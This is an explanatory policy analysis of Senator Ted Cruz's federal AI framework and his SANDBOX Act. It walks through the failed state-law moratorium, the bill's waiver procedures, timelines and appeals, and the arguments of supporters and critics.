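# Ted Cruz's AI agenda after the failed moratorium: the SANDBOX Act and his federal framework

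## What Cruz proposed after the moratorium failed

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. On 10 September 2025 he published a five-part outline for federal law on artificial intelligence (the Cruz framework). He also announced its first bill, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would let companies obtain temporary waivers from federal regulations. Ten weeks earlier the Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Cruz had championed. Congress had not enacted the SANDBOX Act by December 2026.

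As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz largely decides which of its bills get a hearing and a vote. Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the committee had received about 37 percent of all Senate AI bills since January 2025, compared with 16 and 9 percent for the next two committees. Kraus also credits Cruz with the only major AI bill Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release in 2022, the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent.

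Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt states by writing a national standard or by forbidding them to act without replacing their rules. It took the second approach in 1998, when the Internet Tax Freedom Act temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. Lawmakers kept renewing the bar and eventually made it permanent. Erwin's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* offers this history as a model for AI.

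A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* traces sandboxes to a 2016 British scheme for financial technology. It says Wyoming and Arizona copied the scheme in 2019 and Utah opened a sandbox to every industry in 2021. Regulators are supposed to learn from the tests. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), cites a drone pilot programme from President Trump's first term, which he says produced the data behind a later federal rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight.

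The SANDBOX Act would relax federal rules and leave state laws standing. The moratorium would have done the reverse.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate considered the package under reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass budget legislation without facing a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws looked like such a provision.

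Cruz's committee therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reports that the committee's June 2025 text put $500 million for AI infrastructure into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of more than $42 billion for extending high-speed internet. To qualify, a state would have to pause its AI regulations. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the draft as covering any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Bullock and Arnold thought that private parties, as well as the Commerce Department, could probably sue to enforce the pause.

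Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state could lose by breaking the pause. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it applied to the entire fund. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which already had an AI disclosure law. On her reading, Utah's $317 million would have been frozen even if the state never asked for any of the new money. Bullock and Arnold's view was closer to Cantwell's. They thought a state that accepted any new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its old grant as well. A state that declined the new money faced a narrower risk, which was that the department might withdraw its existing grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and attach the pause when awarding the funds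 again.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the Byrd rule permits, let a revised version through, but political opposition was a bigger obstacle. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists among the opponents 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the term to five years. It would also have spared state laws on matters such as child safety online and artists' voices, so long as these put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, as Morgan and Shepardson (2025) reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day, saying she wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and online privacy before restraining the states.

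The Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment striking the moratorium, a result the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, and Cruz voted for it. Cruz had suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn insisted on a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

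The lopsided vote is a poor measure of what senators thought about preemption. Cruz had wanted the moratorium the day before and presumably still did, but once the deal was dead, voting to keep the text had drawbacks and no benefit. Still, the moratorium faced real Republican opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors could remove the provision if the Democrats stayed united. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment with Democrats, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had been planning his own since early June. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz blamed others, naming China, California's Democratic governor and a teachers' union leader among those who "hated the moratorium", but not the Republican officials who had opposed it.

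### The five parts of the framework

Cruz presented his new plan at a Commerce subcommittee hearing where Kratsios was the witness. It was an outline, not a bill, and Cruz called it "a starting point for discussion". The official hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), includes his short description of each part. Many of the specific items under each part come from press reports and Kraus's analysis.

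The first part, "Unleash American Innovation and Long-Term Growth", contains the SANDBOX Act and also asks Congress to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and open federal datasets for training AI models. Alder, reporting for FedScoop, found no further detail on the datasets. The missing detail matters because federal data range from weather records to medical files. Erwin, who supports the plan, imagined developers using non-sensitive information from the census and from veterans' hospitals. At the hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, doubted that the administration had the data standards to use AI safely.

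Under "Protect Free Speech in the Age of AI", Cruz mainly targets government. One item is headed "Stop Government Censorship", and another concerns "jawboning", in which officials pressure private companies to suppress speech without formally ordering it. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) lists two more items: an overhaul of the AI goals of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and action against foreign censorship of Americans. Cruz's prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, singled out "foreign governments" as the censors. At the hearing he said only "Government", which fits the items better, since jawboning in this debate chiefly means pressure from Washington. Kraus notes that disputes over jawboning have so far concerned human speech, and that how the First Amendment applies to an AI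 model's output remains largely unsettled.

Cruz's framework keeps the moratorium's purpose under the heading "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", which includes an item to "Clarify Federal Standards to Prevent Burdensome State AI Regulations". Another item would have Congress "Counter Excessive Foreign Regulation of Americans". The Trump administration was already making that complaint about European digital rules and threatening tariffs over them. Unlike a moratorium, which needs no federal rule, clarifying federal standards implies that there will be one. Roll Call noted that Cruz did not say at the launch what it would contain. Cruz asked Kratsios whether the administration supported preempting state laws such as those of California and Colorado, and Kratsios said that his office wanted to work with Congress on it. Erwin interpreted this as a renewed call for a moratorium,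 but in that exchange Cruz spoke of preemption, not a moratorium.

Cruz plainly asks for more protection against AI only in "Stop Nefarious Uses of AI Against Americans". He wants Congress to act on AI impersonation scams, particularly those aimed at the elderly, and to "Expand Take It Down Act Principles to Safeguard American Schoolchildren". Kraus finds the request about schoolchildren unclear, because the act already protects them against sexually explicit deepfakes. Roll Call took it to mean a wider federal policy against AI-generated sexual depictions of children.

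The last part, "Defend Human Value and Dignity", is the vaguest. Its two known items are "Reinvigorate Bioethical Considerations in Federal Policy" and "Oppose AI-Driven Eugenics". Cruz didn't name any practice he wanted Congress to forbid or any agency to carry out the bioethics item. Erwin connects the eugenics item with gene editing, which is a plausible guess about what Cruz meant.

On launch day, only one of the framework's dozen or so items existed as legislative text. Erwin reported that this was the SANDBOX Act and that the rest were principles meant to produce legislation shortly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cruz Unveils First AI Bill in 5-Pillar Framework* likewise described the act as the first in a series of bills Cruz planned to introduce. Other senators have since introduced bills on the same subjects. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists an Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention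 Act (S. 3495) from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican. The White House issued its own, separate legislative framework in March 2026, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections.

### What Cruz took from the AI Action Plan

Much of Cruz's outline was already administration policy. On 23 July 2025 the White House had published its AI Action Plan, a list of tasks for federal agencies that also included faster permits, better access to federal data, a rewriting of NIST's guidance on AI risk, and resistance to state regulation. Cruz added a demand for legislation. "Executive orders alone aren't sufficient", he said in the press release, and Kratsios agreed at the hearing that the executive branch could do only so much by itself.

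The Commerce Committee says that the White House endorsed Cruz's sandbox and that Cruz had called for one before the White House did. But the White House plan supports sandboxes in general more than Cruz's particular design. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy, proposes "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" where researchers and companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools "while committing to open sharing of data and results". Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable them, with support from NIST. OSTP has no role in that passage, whereas Cruz's bill would have it coordinate the whole programme and decide appeals. When Cantwell asked Kratsios whether he had in mind an AI czar "waving a wand every day saying no and yes", he replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies."

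The recommendation also appears under the heading "Enable AI Adoption" rather than in the chapter on red tape. Under that heading, the White House says large organisations are slow to adopt AI, and blames distrust of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A waiver can help only with the regulation.

Cruz quoted the plan selectively on state regulation. He told the hearing that it limits federal funding for states that are "unduly restrictive of AI". The plan does direct agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, which is the moratorium's method on a smaller scale. But the phrase "unduly restrictive" comes from a passage on leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much. Cruz omitted this protection for states both at the hearing and in a later op-ed.

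### China, the internet and fifty sets of rules

Competition with China is the reason Cruz gives first and most often. In his September 2025 op-ed, *Will AI's Future be American?*, he describes China's plan to embed AI in 90 percent of its economy by 2030. He argues that whoever leads in AI will set the values that come with it, and that a Chinese victory would mean "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion".

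Even if all of that is right and American leadership is worth a good deal, it remains unclear which rules stand in its way. Kraus grants that deregulation can speed up AI development but points to measures that help the United States against China by adding rules. One is the CHIPS Act, a complicated law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Another is a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton that would require location tracking in advanced AI chips so that officials could enforce export controls. To justify a waiver programme by the race with China, Cruz needs evidence that specific federal rules are holding back specific products.

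His historical argument partly explains why he expects to find such rules. Cruz writes that in the 1990s leaders of both parties chose a light touch for the internet and preempted state taxation of it, which led to decades of American dominance, while Europe regulated heavily and fell behind. Kraus finds this account too simple. In the same era, the federal government brought an antitrust case against Microsoft and Congress passed a children's online privacy law, and most of the major European technology rules came after the American companies were already dominant. Kraus accepts that some European rules held companies back, but not that they explain the whole gap.

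Cruz also argues that state AI laws are redundant. He says criminal, contract, consumer protection and child safety law already apply to AI, and that courts are applying them. He calls laws such as Colorado's and California's "needlessly duplicative and punitive", and counts more than a thousand other state bills. But Blackburn suggested at the September hearing that at least some state laws fill a gap, saying states had stepped in on copyright because Congress "has proven incapable of passing legislation" to protect creative work.

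The argument against a patchwork of state laws is better. Kratsios told the hearing that differing state rules favour large technology companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over small ones. Kraus sees support for the general point in Europe, where a growing business must cope with 27 national regimes wherever the European Union has no common rule. But the large companies do not seem to value this advantage, since Google and OpenAI were among those who wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. The European example also favours a single rule, which could be a strict one. Cruz had not yet described his federal standard, which would determine whether his version protected people as well as the state laws it displaced.

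## How the SANDBOX Act's waivers would work

The SANDBOX Act would give OSTP one year from enactment to open the waiver programme. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors for Cruz's bill and no action after its introduction, so this section analyses the September 2025 text.

### Which rules and which companies

A company could ask for a waiver of any "covered provision". The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) takes most of its definition of the term from the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn new regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* calls that law's definition broad. It covers agency statements "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", which includes interpretive rules as well as formal regulations. The U.S. Code excludes rules aimed at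 particular parties, rules on agency personnel, and internal procedures that barely affect outsiders. Cruz's bill adds guidance, bulletins and lists of frequently asked questions.

Companies could not obtain waivers of statutes, but they could obtain waivers of rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to adopt. If a statute itself requires companies to do something, they would have to keep doing it even if the agency's rule were waived. But if the statute only requires an agency to write a rule, waiving that rule would remove the company's whole duty, even though Congress wanted the duty to exist. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* points out that state law would also stay in force.

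Many companies could apply, because the bill covers any product, service, business model or production method that uses AI "in whole or in part". A manufacturer with one AI system on its assembly line would qualify as easily as an AI developer. A foreign company could apply if it set up an American business within 180 days of signing its waiver agreement. Applicants would have to disclose criminal convictions, but a conviction would not disqualify them. The programme is for offering products "on a limited basis", but the bill doesn't define that phrase or cap the number of customers.

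### From application to waiver

An applicant would identify each rule it wanted waived, explain why, and state how long it needed the waiver. It would also describe how the product would benefit consumers, make the applicant's business more efficient, expand economic opportunities, create jobs or advance AI. Because the bill joins these with "or", greater business efficiency alone would meet this requirement. The applicant would also have to explain why the benefits outweighed the risks and how it would reduce those risks.

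The bill lists three kinds of risk: health and safety risk, risk of economic damage, and risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices as the Federal Trade Commission defines them. Health and safety risk is roughly the likelihood of injury, death or serious illness. Economic damage covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", such as a self-driving car hitting a parked one, and not losses from a bad investment recommendation. An agency worried about purely financial losses would have to treat them as unfair or deceptive trade practices. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not named, so an agency would also have to fit them into one of the three categories.

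OSTP would have 14 days to send a completed application to each agency that enforces or implements a rule the applicant wants waived. The agency would consult companies and technical experts, weigh benefits against risks, and decide within 90 days, though it could request one 30-day extension. A refusal would take more work than an approval, because the agency would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why neither partial approval nor changes to the plan could solve the problem.

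If the agency missed its deadline, the Director would have to presume that it did not object and could proceed with the application, though approval would not be automatic. A missed deadline would also weaken the safeguards, because the company's written agreement must set terms for reducing any risk "described in the record of the agency decision", and an agency that never replied would have left no such record. The Director could still negotiate protections but would not have to.

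A company refused a waiver could appeal to the Director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" the agency had raised. The Director could then approve the waiver over the agency's objection. Because the bill uses the general federal definition of an agency, this power would extend to independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The power to overrule agencies appears to conflict with Kratsios's assurance to Cantwell that agencies would make the decisions.

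Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, has a sandbox bill that covers all industries. Like Cruz's bill, a U.S. Senate draft of Lee's has a central office that refers applications to agencies and hears appeals. Lee introduced the latest version, the U.S. Senate's *To establish a regulatory sandbox program* (2026), in March 2026.

After a waiver is granted, the Director would have 45 days to give the company a written agreement. The waiver would take effect only once the company, the Director and the agency head had all signed it. The bill has no procedure for an agency head who loses an appeal and then declines to sign. An agency might try to use such a refusal as a veto, though a court could well conclude that Congress did not mean to let it undo the result of the appeal.

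The deadlines add up as follows, in days from a completed application:

| Step | Agency never replies | Agency takes an extension, refuses and loses the appeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| OSTP forwards the application | 14 | 14 |
| Agency's time to decide | 90 | 120 |
| Director decides the appeal | – | 60 |
| Director provides the agreement | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **149** | **239** |

Without the extension, the contested case would take 209 days. Neither total is guaranteed, because the bill sets no deadline for the Director to act once an agency has missed its own, and the contested total leaves out the time a company needs to write its appeal.

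An agency could also lengthen the process by recommending changes that would make the application acceptable. The company would have 60 days to revise it, and the agency up to 60 more to review the new version. If the agency had already used its extension, refused again and lost an appeal, the company might not get its agreement until day 359, which is still a short wait compared with the life of a waiver.

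### How long a waiver lasts and how it ends

Each waiver would last two years, with up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The Director "shall grant" a renewal unless circumstances had changed enough to require a new application, or the company had broken its agreement and could not correct the breach. The agency that enforces the rule would have no vote on renewals. New evidence of harm would probably count as a change in circumstances, but the Director would decide whether it did.

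The programme would end 12 years after OSTP established it unless Congress reauthorised it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* notes. Only waivers that began in the first two years could therefore run for their full ten years before the programme expired. The bill has no provision for waivers still running when the programme ends.

During the waiver, a company would have to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The report would be due within 72 hours of the incident, rather than of its discovery. The company would also have to report to the Director 40 days after the waiver began, 30 days after the halfway point and 30 days before expiry. These reports would cover the number of customers, any unexpected risks and what the company had done to repair harm. The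 company would have to keep its records and let the Director inspect them on request.

The company would have to tell consumers, on a public website or something similar, that it was taking part in the programme, that it could still face civil lawsuits, and that the product was a temporary demonstration that might end after two years or sooner. If the product was still being tested, the company would also have to warn that it might not work as intended. The company would not have to reveal trade secrets.

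The Director could revoke a waiver if a company broke its agreement, but only after giving it 30 days to correct the problem, and could grant further 30-day periods. The bill contains no emergency power to suspend a waiver, but the agency could seek penalties for a breach without waiting for revocation, because the company is protected from enforcement only while it complies. If a product injured people while its maker kept to the agreement, the Director would have no express ground for revocation, so much would depend on how carefully the agencies and OSTP had written the agreement.

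### Lawsuits and court review

Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* describes the programme as, in effect, government-wide enforcement discretion. The government would agree not to prosecute a company, fine it or suspend its licence for breaking the rules named in the waiver. The company could still be prosecuted for other offences.

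Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages (compensation for a proven loss) or an equitable remedy (such as a court order to stop an activity). But the bill does not mention punitive damages, or the fixed sums that some laws award without proof of loss. It also creates no new right to sue, so if only the government can enforce a rule today, consumers could not enforce it themselves once the government had agreed to stop.

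People could also challenge some of the government's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make and defend decisions. Courts normally review only "final agency action" under that act. The bill applies this label to an agency's record of its decision, the grant of a renewal, a revocation, and the Director's failure to provide a written agreement. It does not clearly cover the Director's ruling on an appeal, or an approval that followed an agency's silence, since that would leave no agency record to challenge. A court might still treat either as final action, but a consumer group opposing the waiver would have to win that argument first.

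### A lender and the credit-denial rule

When OSTP asked which federal rules held back AI, the US Chamber of Commerce recommended relaxing the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, Kraus reports. Some AI models are hard to interpret, so a lender may not know which of a model's many inputs led to a refusal.

The rule is part of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on the compliance website BankersOnline, quotes the key passage. A lender's explanation must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough to tell applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying credit score.

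To help lenders comply, the CFPB provides a sample form with boxes for common reasons, such as an incomplete application or too few credit references. In parallel instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the Federal Reserve warns lenders not to tick the closest box if it was not the factor they used.

A waiver could lift all of this, but not the underlying statute. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* normally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. A rejected applicant is entitled to a statement of reasons, which is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The lender could provide the statement automatically or tell the applicant how to request one. The statutory ban on discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics would also remain.

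The lender would therefore gain less than the Chamber might hope. It could argue that "your score was too low" is a specific reason, which Regulation B now rules out. But regulators could still enforce the statute, and a court might well reject the argument, because an applicant learns almost nothing from a bare score about what produced it. A lender that could not work out why its model had refused someone would still have trouble complying with the statute. Congress would have to amend the statute to remove that obstacle.

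The example also shows one difficulty with the bill, which is that several agencies can have authority over the same rule. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) assigns enforcement against banks to the federal banking agencies and also gives the CFPB a role, so a bank's application might go to more than one agency. If they disagreed, the Director would approve the application in part and specify which rules were waived. Partial approval works when each agency is responsible for a different rule, but not when two of them disagree about the same one.

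The bill also leaves unclear how a waiver would affect private lawsuits. The credit statute's requirements include the CFPB's regulations, so a rejected applicant can now sue a lender for breaking Regulation B. If a waiver only stops government enforcement, the applicant could still sue over the rule. If it suspends the rule itself for that lender, the applicant would have to rely on the statute alone. The clause preserving consumers' existing rights favours the first interpretation.

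Even on that interpretation, the applicant could lose the punitive damages of up to $10,000 that the credit statute allows in an individual case, because the bill's protection does not extend to them. These damages matter because the loss caused by a vague letter is hard to quantify. An applicant could still seek them for a breach of the statute itself, but the lender might invoke the statute's defence for acts done in good faith with the approval of an authorised CFPB official. That defence would be plausible if the CFPB had granted the waiver, but weaker if the Director had granted it over the CFPB's objection.

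### Waivers that the Director requests

The Director could also apply for a waiver without any company asking for one. The only test would be whether, "in the opinion of the Director", the waiver would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. The agencies would review the application on the usual timetable. If an agency refused, the Director would prepare a statement answering its objections and then decide whether that statement was good enough. Kraus concludes that OSTP could therefore approve its own appeal.

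Once the waiver was approved, the Director would publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone could apply to use it. If the Director obtained a waiver of the credit-denial rule, for example, each lender that wanted to use it would need a written agreement and would have to meet any further requirements the Director set. But the bill does not require the CFPB to conduct a new 90-day review of each lender's product. A waiver obtained this way could come close to a general exemption for an industry, even though each participant's relief would formally be temporary.

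### Fast-track repeal

In its press release, the Senate Commerce Committee described reports to Congress on how often agencies had waived or modified rules, but did not mention that the bill would also create a special procedure for permanently repealing those rules. Each year, by the first day after 1 May when both chambers are in session, the Director would send Congress a message recommending rules to repeal or amend.

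The recommendations are supposed to be based on evidence that companies could operate safely without the rules. But the bill also tells the Director to list any rule that should be repealed "for any reason", which could include rules that no company had tried operating without. Another clause requires the Director to explain why every rule that was waived, or for which an agency refused a waiver, should be amended or repealed. Taken literally, the Director would have to argue against a rule even if the sandbox had shown that people needed it. This may be a drafting mistake, since elsewhere the bill lets the Director choose what to recommend.

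Any member of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution containing some or all of the listed changes. It would have to pass both chambers within 60 legislative days of Congress receiving the message and, like other joint resolutions, go to the president. Existing law offers a fast track for overturning recent rules. Kraus notes that Cruz's version would also cover old rules and let Congress amend a rule instead of removing it.

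In both chambers, a committee would have 10 legislative days to act on a resolution before losing control of it. In the House, members could then vote without debate on whether to take it up, and could debate the resolution for no more than two hours. These limits would let a majority get a resolution to a final vote quickly.

The Senate procedure is less complete. Senators could not debate the motion to take up the resolution, so opponents could not filibuster at that stage. But the bill sets no limit on debate over the resolution itself, so under the Senate's ordinary rules, opponents could keep talking until 60 senators voted to end debate. Kraus's claim that the process would involve no filibusters therefore goes further than the text supports. The existing fast track, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), limits Senate debate to 10 hours. Cruz's bill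 would need a similar limit to guarantee that a simple majority could repeal a rule.

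## The case for and against the waivers

Permanent repeal is a large part of the bill's appeal to its supporters. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the AI debate has focused on new rules and neglected the old ones that already cover the technology. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey reporting that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. R Street wants policy to improve by trial and error, as markets do, with Congress using the waivers to learn which rules to change.

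Rules written for human operators are the best candidates for waivers. Kraus reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told OSTP that transport regulations are often written this way, which could slow the arrival of self-driving cars, drones and ships. Waiting for an agency to rewrite such a rule delays a company's product for the people it would benefit. Cruz's example of what AI can offer is diagnostic software that helps stroke patients recover.

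The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* collects statements from 22 supporters of the SANDBOX Act. The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, liked the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators" and offers a route to permanent reform. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, welcomed the bill's "regulatory flexibility". Some of the best-known supporters were more guarded. The US Chamber of Commerce praised Cruz for recognising the value that sandboxes "can offer", and Microsoft said only that it looked forward to working with the committee on the bill. Alliance for the Future praised the bill for helping to avoid a patchwork of state laws, although it would leave those laws in place.

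### The opponents' case

Opponents' first concern is for the people the rules protect. On the day Cruz introduced the bill, Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* complained that it would turn Americans into "test subjects". In December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the bill, signed by about 80 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and environmental groups. They argue that companies would gain from the waivers while consumers, workers and the environment bore the risk. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)* says the group signed partly because of the safety, environmental and financial effects of a largely unregulated AI build-out.

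In September 2026, the liberal Center for American Progress published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Goodwin points out in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that Congress has for decades let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration exempt companies from their rules. The new element in Cruz's bill is that one White House office could overrule nearly any agency that refused a waiver.

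Some critics overstate what a waiver could cover. The American Prospect suggests that Elon Musk's company xAI could get a waiver from the Clean Air Act, and an employer could get one from the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination. Both are statutes, which the bill cannot waive. But agencies write rules that determine much of what such statutes require, so the concern about pollution or workplace safety still applies.

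A narrower sandbox might not satisfy these groups. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that 78 organisations asked the Senate in August 2026 to remove "AI Innovation Labs" from the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets. The labs would let companies test AI in financial services under relaxed oversight. The organisations said companies could keep developing AI under the existing rules.

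On the right, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, would leave sandboxes to the states. In *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?*, published in American Thinker, he holds up Texas as the model and warns that OSTP would pick which companies could avoid regulation. State sandboxes would keep that power out of Washington, but a state like Texas can suspend only its own rules, so it could not exempt a carmaker from a federal one. Cruz's bill would also let the state programmes continue. It requires the Director to share information with them and accept joint applications from companies that want relief from both governments.

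### Do federal rules hold AI back?

Public Citizen's J.B. Branch says claims that regulation is holding AI companies back are "simply not true", and offers the companies' record valuations as proof. High valuations show that investors expect AI companies to prosper under the present rules. They are much weaker evidence about a bank, hospital or carmaker that wants to use AI and runs into a rule written for something else. Most of the obstacles that industry named to OSTP involve rules of that kind.

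Besides the transport rules and the Chamber's complaint about explaining credit denials, Kraus describes a request from Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that the Federal Reserve make sure its 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models did not cover generative AI. Evidence that this guidance slows banks down would not prove that it is obsolete. A bank that cannot satisfy its supervisor about a model's risks may be better off not using the model, just as a lender that cannot explain its refusals may be using the wrong model. The Deloitte figures have a similar weakness, because a rule that nobody has updated may still work.

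The transport example is more persuasive, because a requirement that exists only to help a human driver serves no purpose in a driverless car. Even so, Kraus argues that self-driving cars probably need new standards rather than none. The bill lets an agency modify a rule instead of waiving it, but does nothing to encourage this.

Agencies can also remove some obstacles without a new law. The Federal Reserve could grant Business Roundtable's request by changing its own guidance. Kraus notes that the Trump administration had already withdrawn some AI guidance and told agencies to plan to repeal ten rules for each new one. The bill would matter most where an agency was unwilling to act or would take years to do so.

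It is unclear how common such cases are. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 44 percent of US-based AI developers and 59 percent of small European ones said regulation had delayed their products. But companies have a reason to blame regulation, and the US figure does not separate federal rules from state ones. Better evidence would come from tracking products that a specific federal rule had supposedly delayed. If they reached customers soon after an agency lifted the rule, while similar products still under it did not, supporters would have a strong case. If lifting the rule made no difference, the obstacle was probably cost, weak demand or some other law.

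### Who should have the last word?

The best reason to let companies appeal to someone outside the agency is that officials can expect blame if a product they approved hurts someone, but the people a blocked product would have helped rarely know to complain. Agencies also drop their own experiments. Nabil (2025) notes in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended two of its programmes for easing rules in 2022, under President Biden, and announced their return in early 2025, under President Trump.

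Nabil, who works at the free-market National Taxpayers Union Foundation, nevertheless opposes giving the Director the final decision. OSTP is not a regulator, has no enforcement powers, and lacks the specialist knowledge of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Department of Transportation. Nabil would have the FDA run a sandbox for medical devices and the financial regulators jointly run one for finance. Better-informed agencies would then make the decisions, but an overcautious agency would be judging whether its own rules are too strict.

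The Director would have the most freedom when an agency had no time to study an application. *The American Prospect* notes that the bill does not limit how many applications a company may file or how many rules each may cover, and that agencies had recently lost staff to the administration's cuts. It expects companies to flood agencies with applications. The Director might then decide without advice from anyone who knew the rule, though Public Citizen goes too far in calling the result an automatic waiver.

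Critics on both the left and right also argue that White House control could lead to favouritism. Goodwin, policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, sees the bill as part of a pattern of presidents granting exemptions to individual companies. He points out that the Trump administration invited factories to request relief from air pollution standards by email, and temporarily exempted the drug company Pfizer from tariffs in return for its agreement to lower some prices. He fears that a company might one day donate to a presidential library in the hope of getting a waiver.

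Nabil's version of the charge would apply even if every official acted honestly, because the government gives a company an advantage when it lets that company ignore a rule that binds its competitors. *The American Prospect* focuses instead on Kratsios, who worked for the venture capitalist Peter Thiel before entering government. His past job is weak evidence of how he would treat an application, and later Directors would have the same power anyway.

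The bill contains some protection against favouritism. The Director would have to invite public comment and then publish detailed criteria for assessing risk. Each year Congress would receive the name of every company with a waiver, all the application materials, and the reasoning of the agencies and the Director. This partly answers Steinhauser, who asks whether the public would ever learn why Meta had received a waiver and Anthropic had not. However, Congress might not see the documents until months after the decision, and the bill does not require anyone to publish them.

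Goodwin prefers the older waiver laws, under which the agency head decides and the public is notified of a request and can comment on it. Cruz could add a comment period for each application, though this would cause some delay. Another remedy for favouritism is to open each waiver to every similar company, as the bill does with waivers that the Director requests. But this would widen the exemption, which is what the consumer groups fear most.

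After a few years of operation, researchers could test these arguments by comparing approval rates for similar applications from companies with and without political connections. They could also compare injuries and losses under waivers that agencies approved with those under waivers that the Director granted over an agency's objection. If the waivers granted over objections proved as safe as the others, the agencies had probably been too cautious.

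### Are the safeguards enough for ten years?

Cruz told the September 2025 hearing that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass", according to InnovationAus' *US senator proposes AI ‘sandbox’ to ease regulations on Big Tech*. He added that people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That is true of statutes but not of the waived rules. Cruz's better defence is that a company in the sandbox would have to plan for risks, sign an agreement, report harmful incidents and face lawsuits from injured customers.

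The joint letter understates these conditions when it says that companies would only have to post a warning to consumers. Its stronger objection is that an agency reviewing an application would have to consult the private sector and technical experts, but not the people whom the product might harm.

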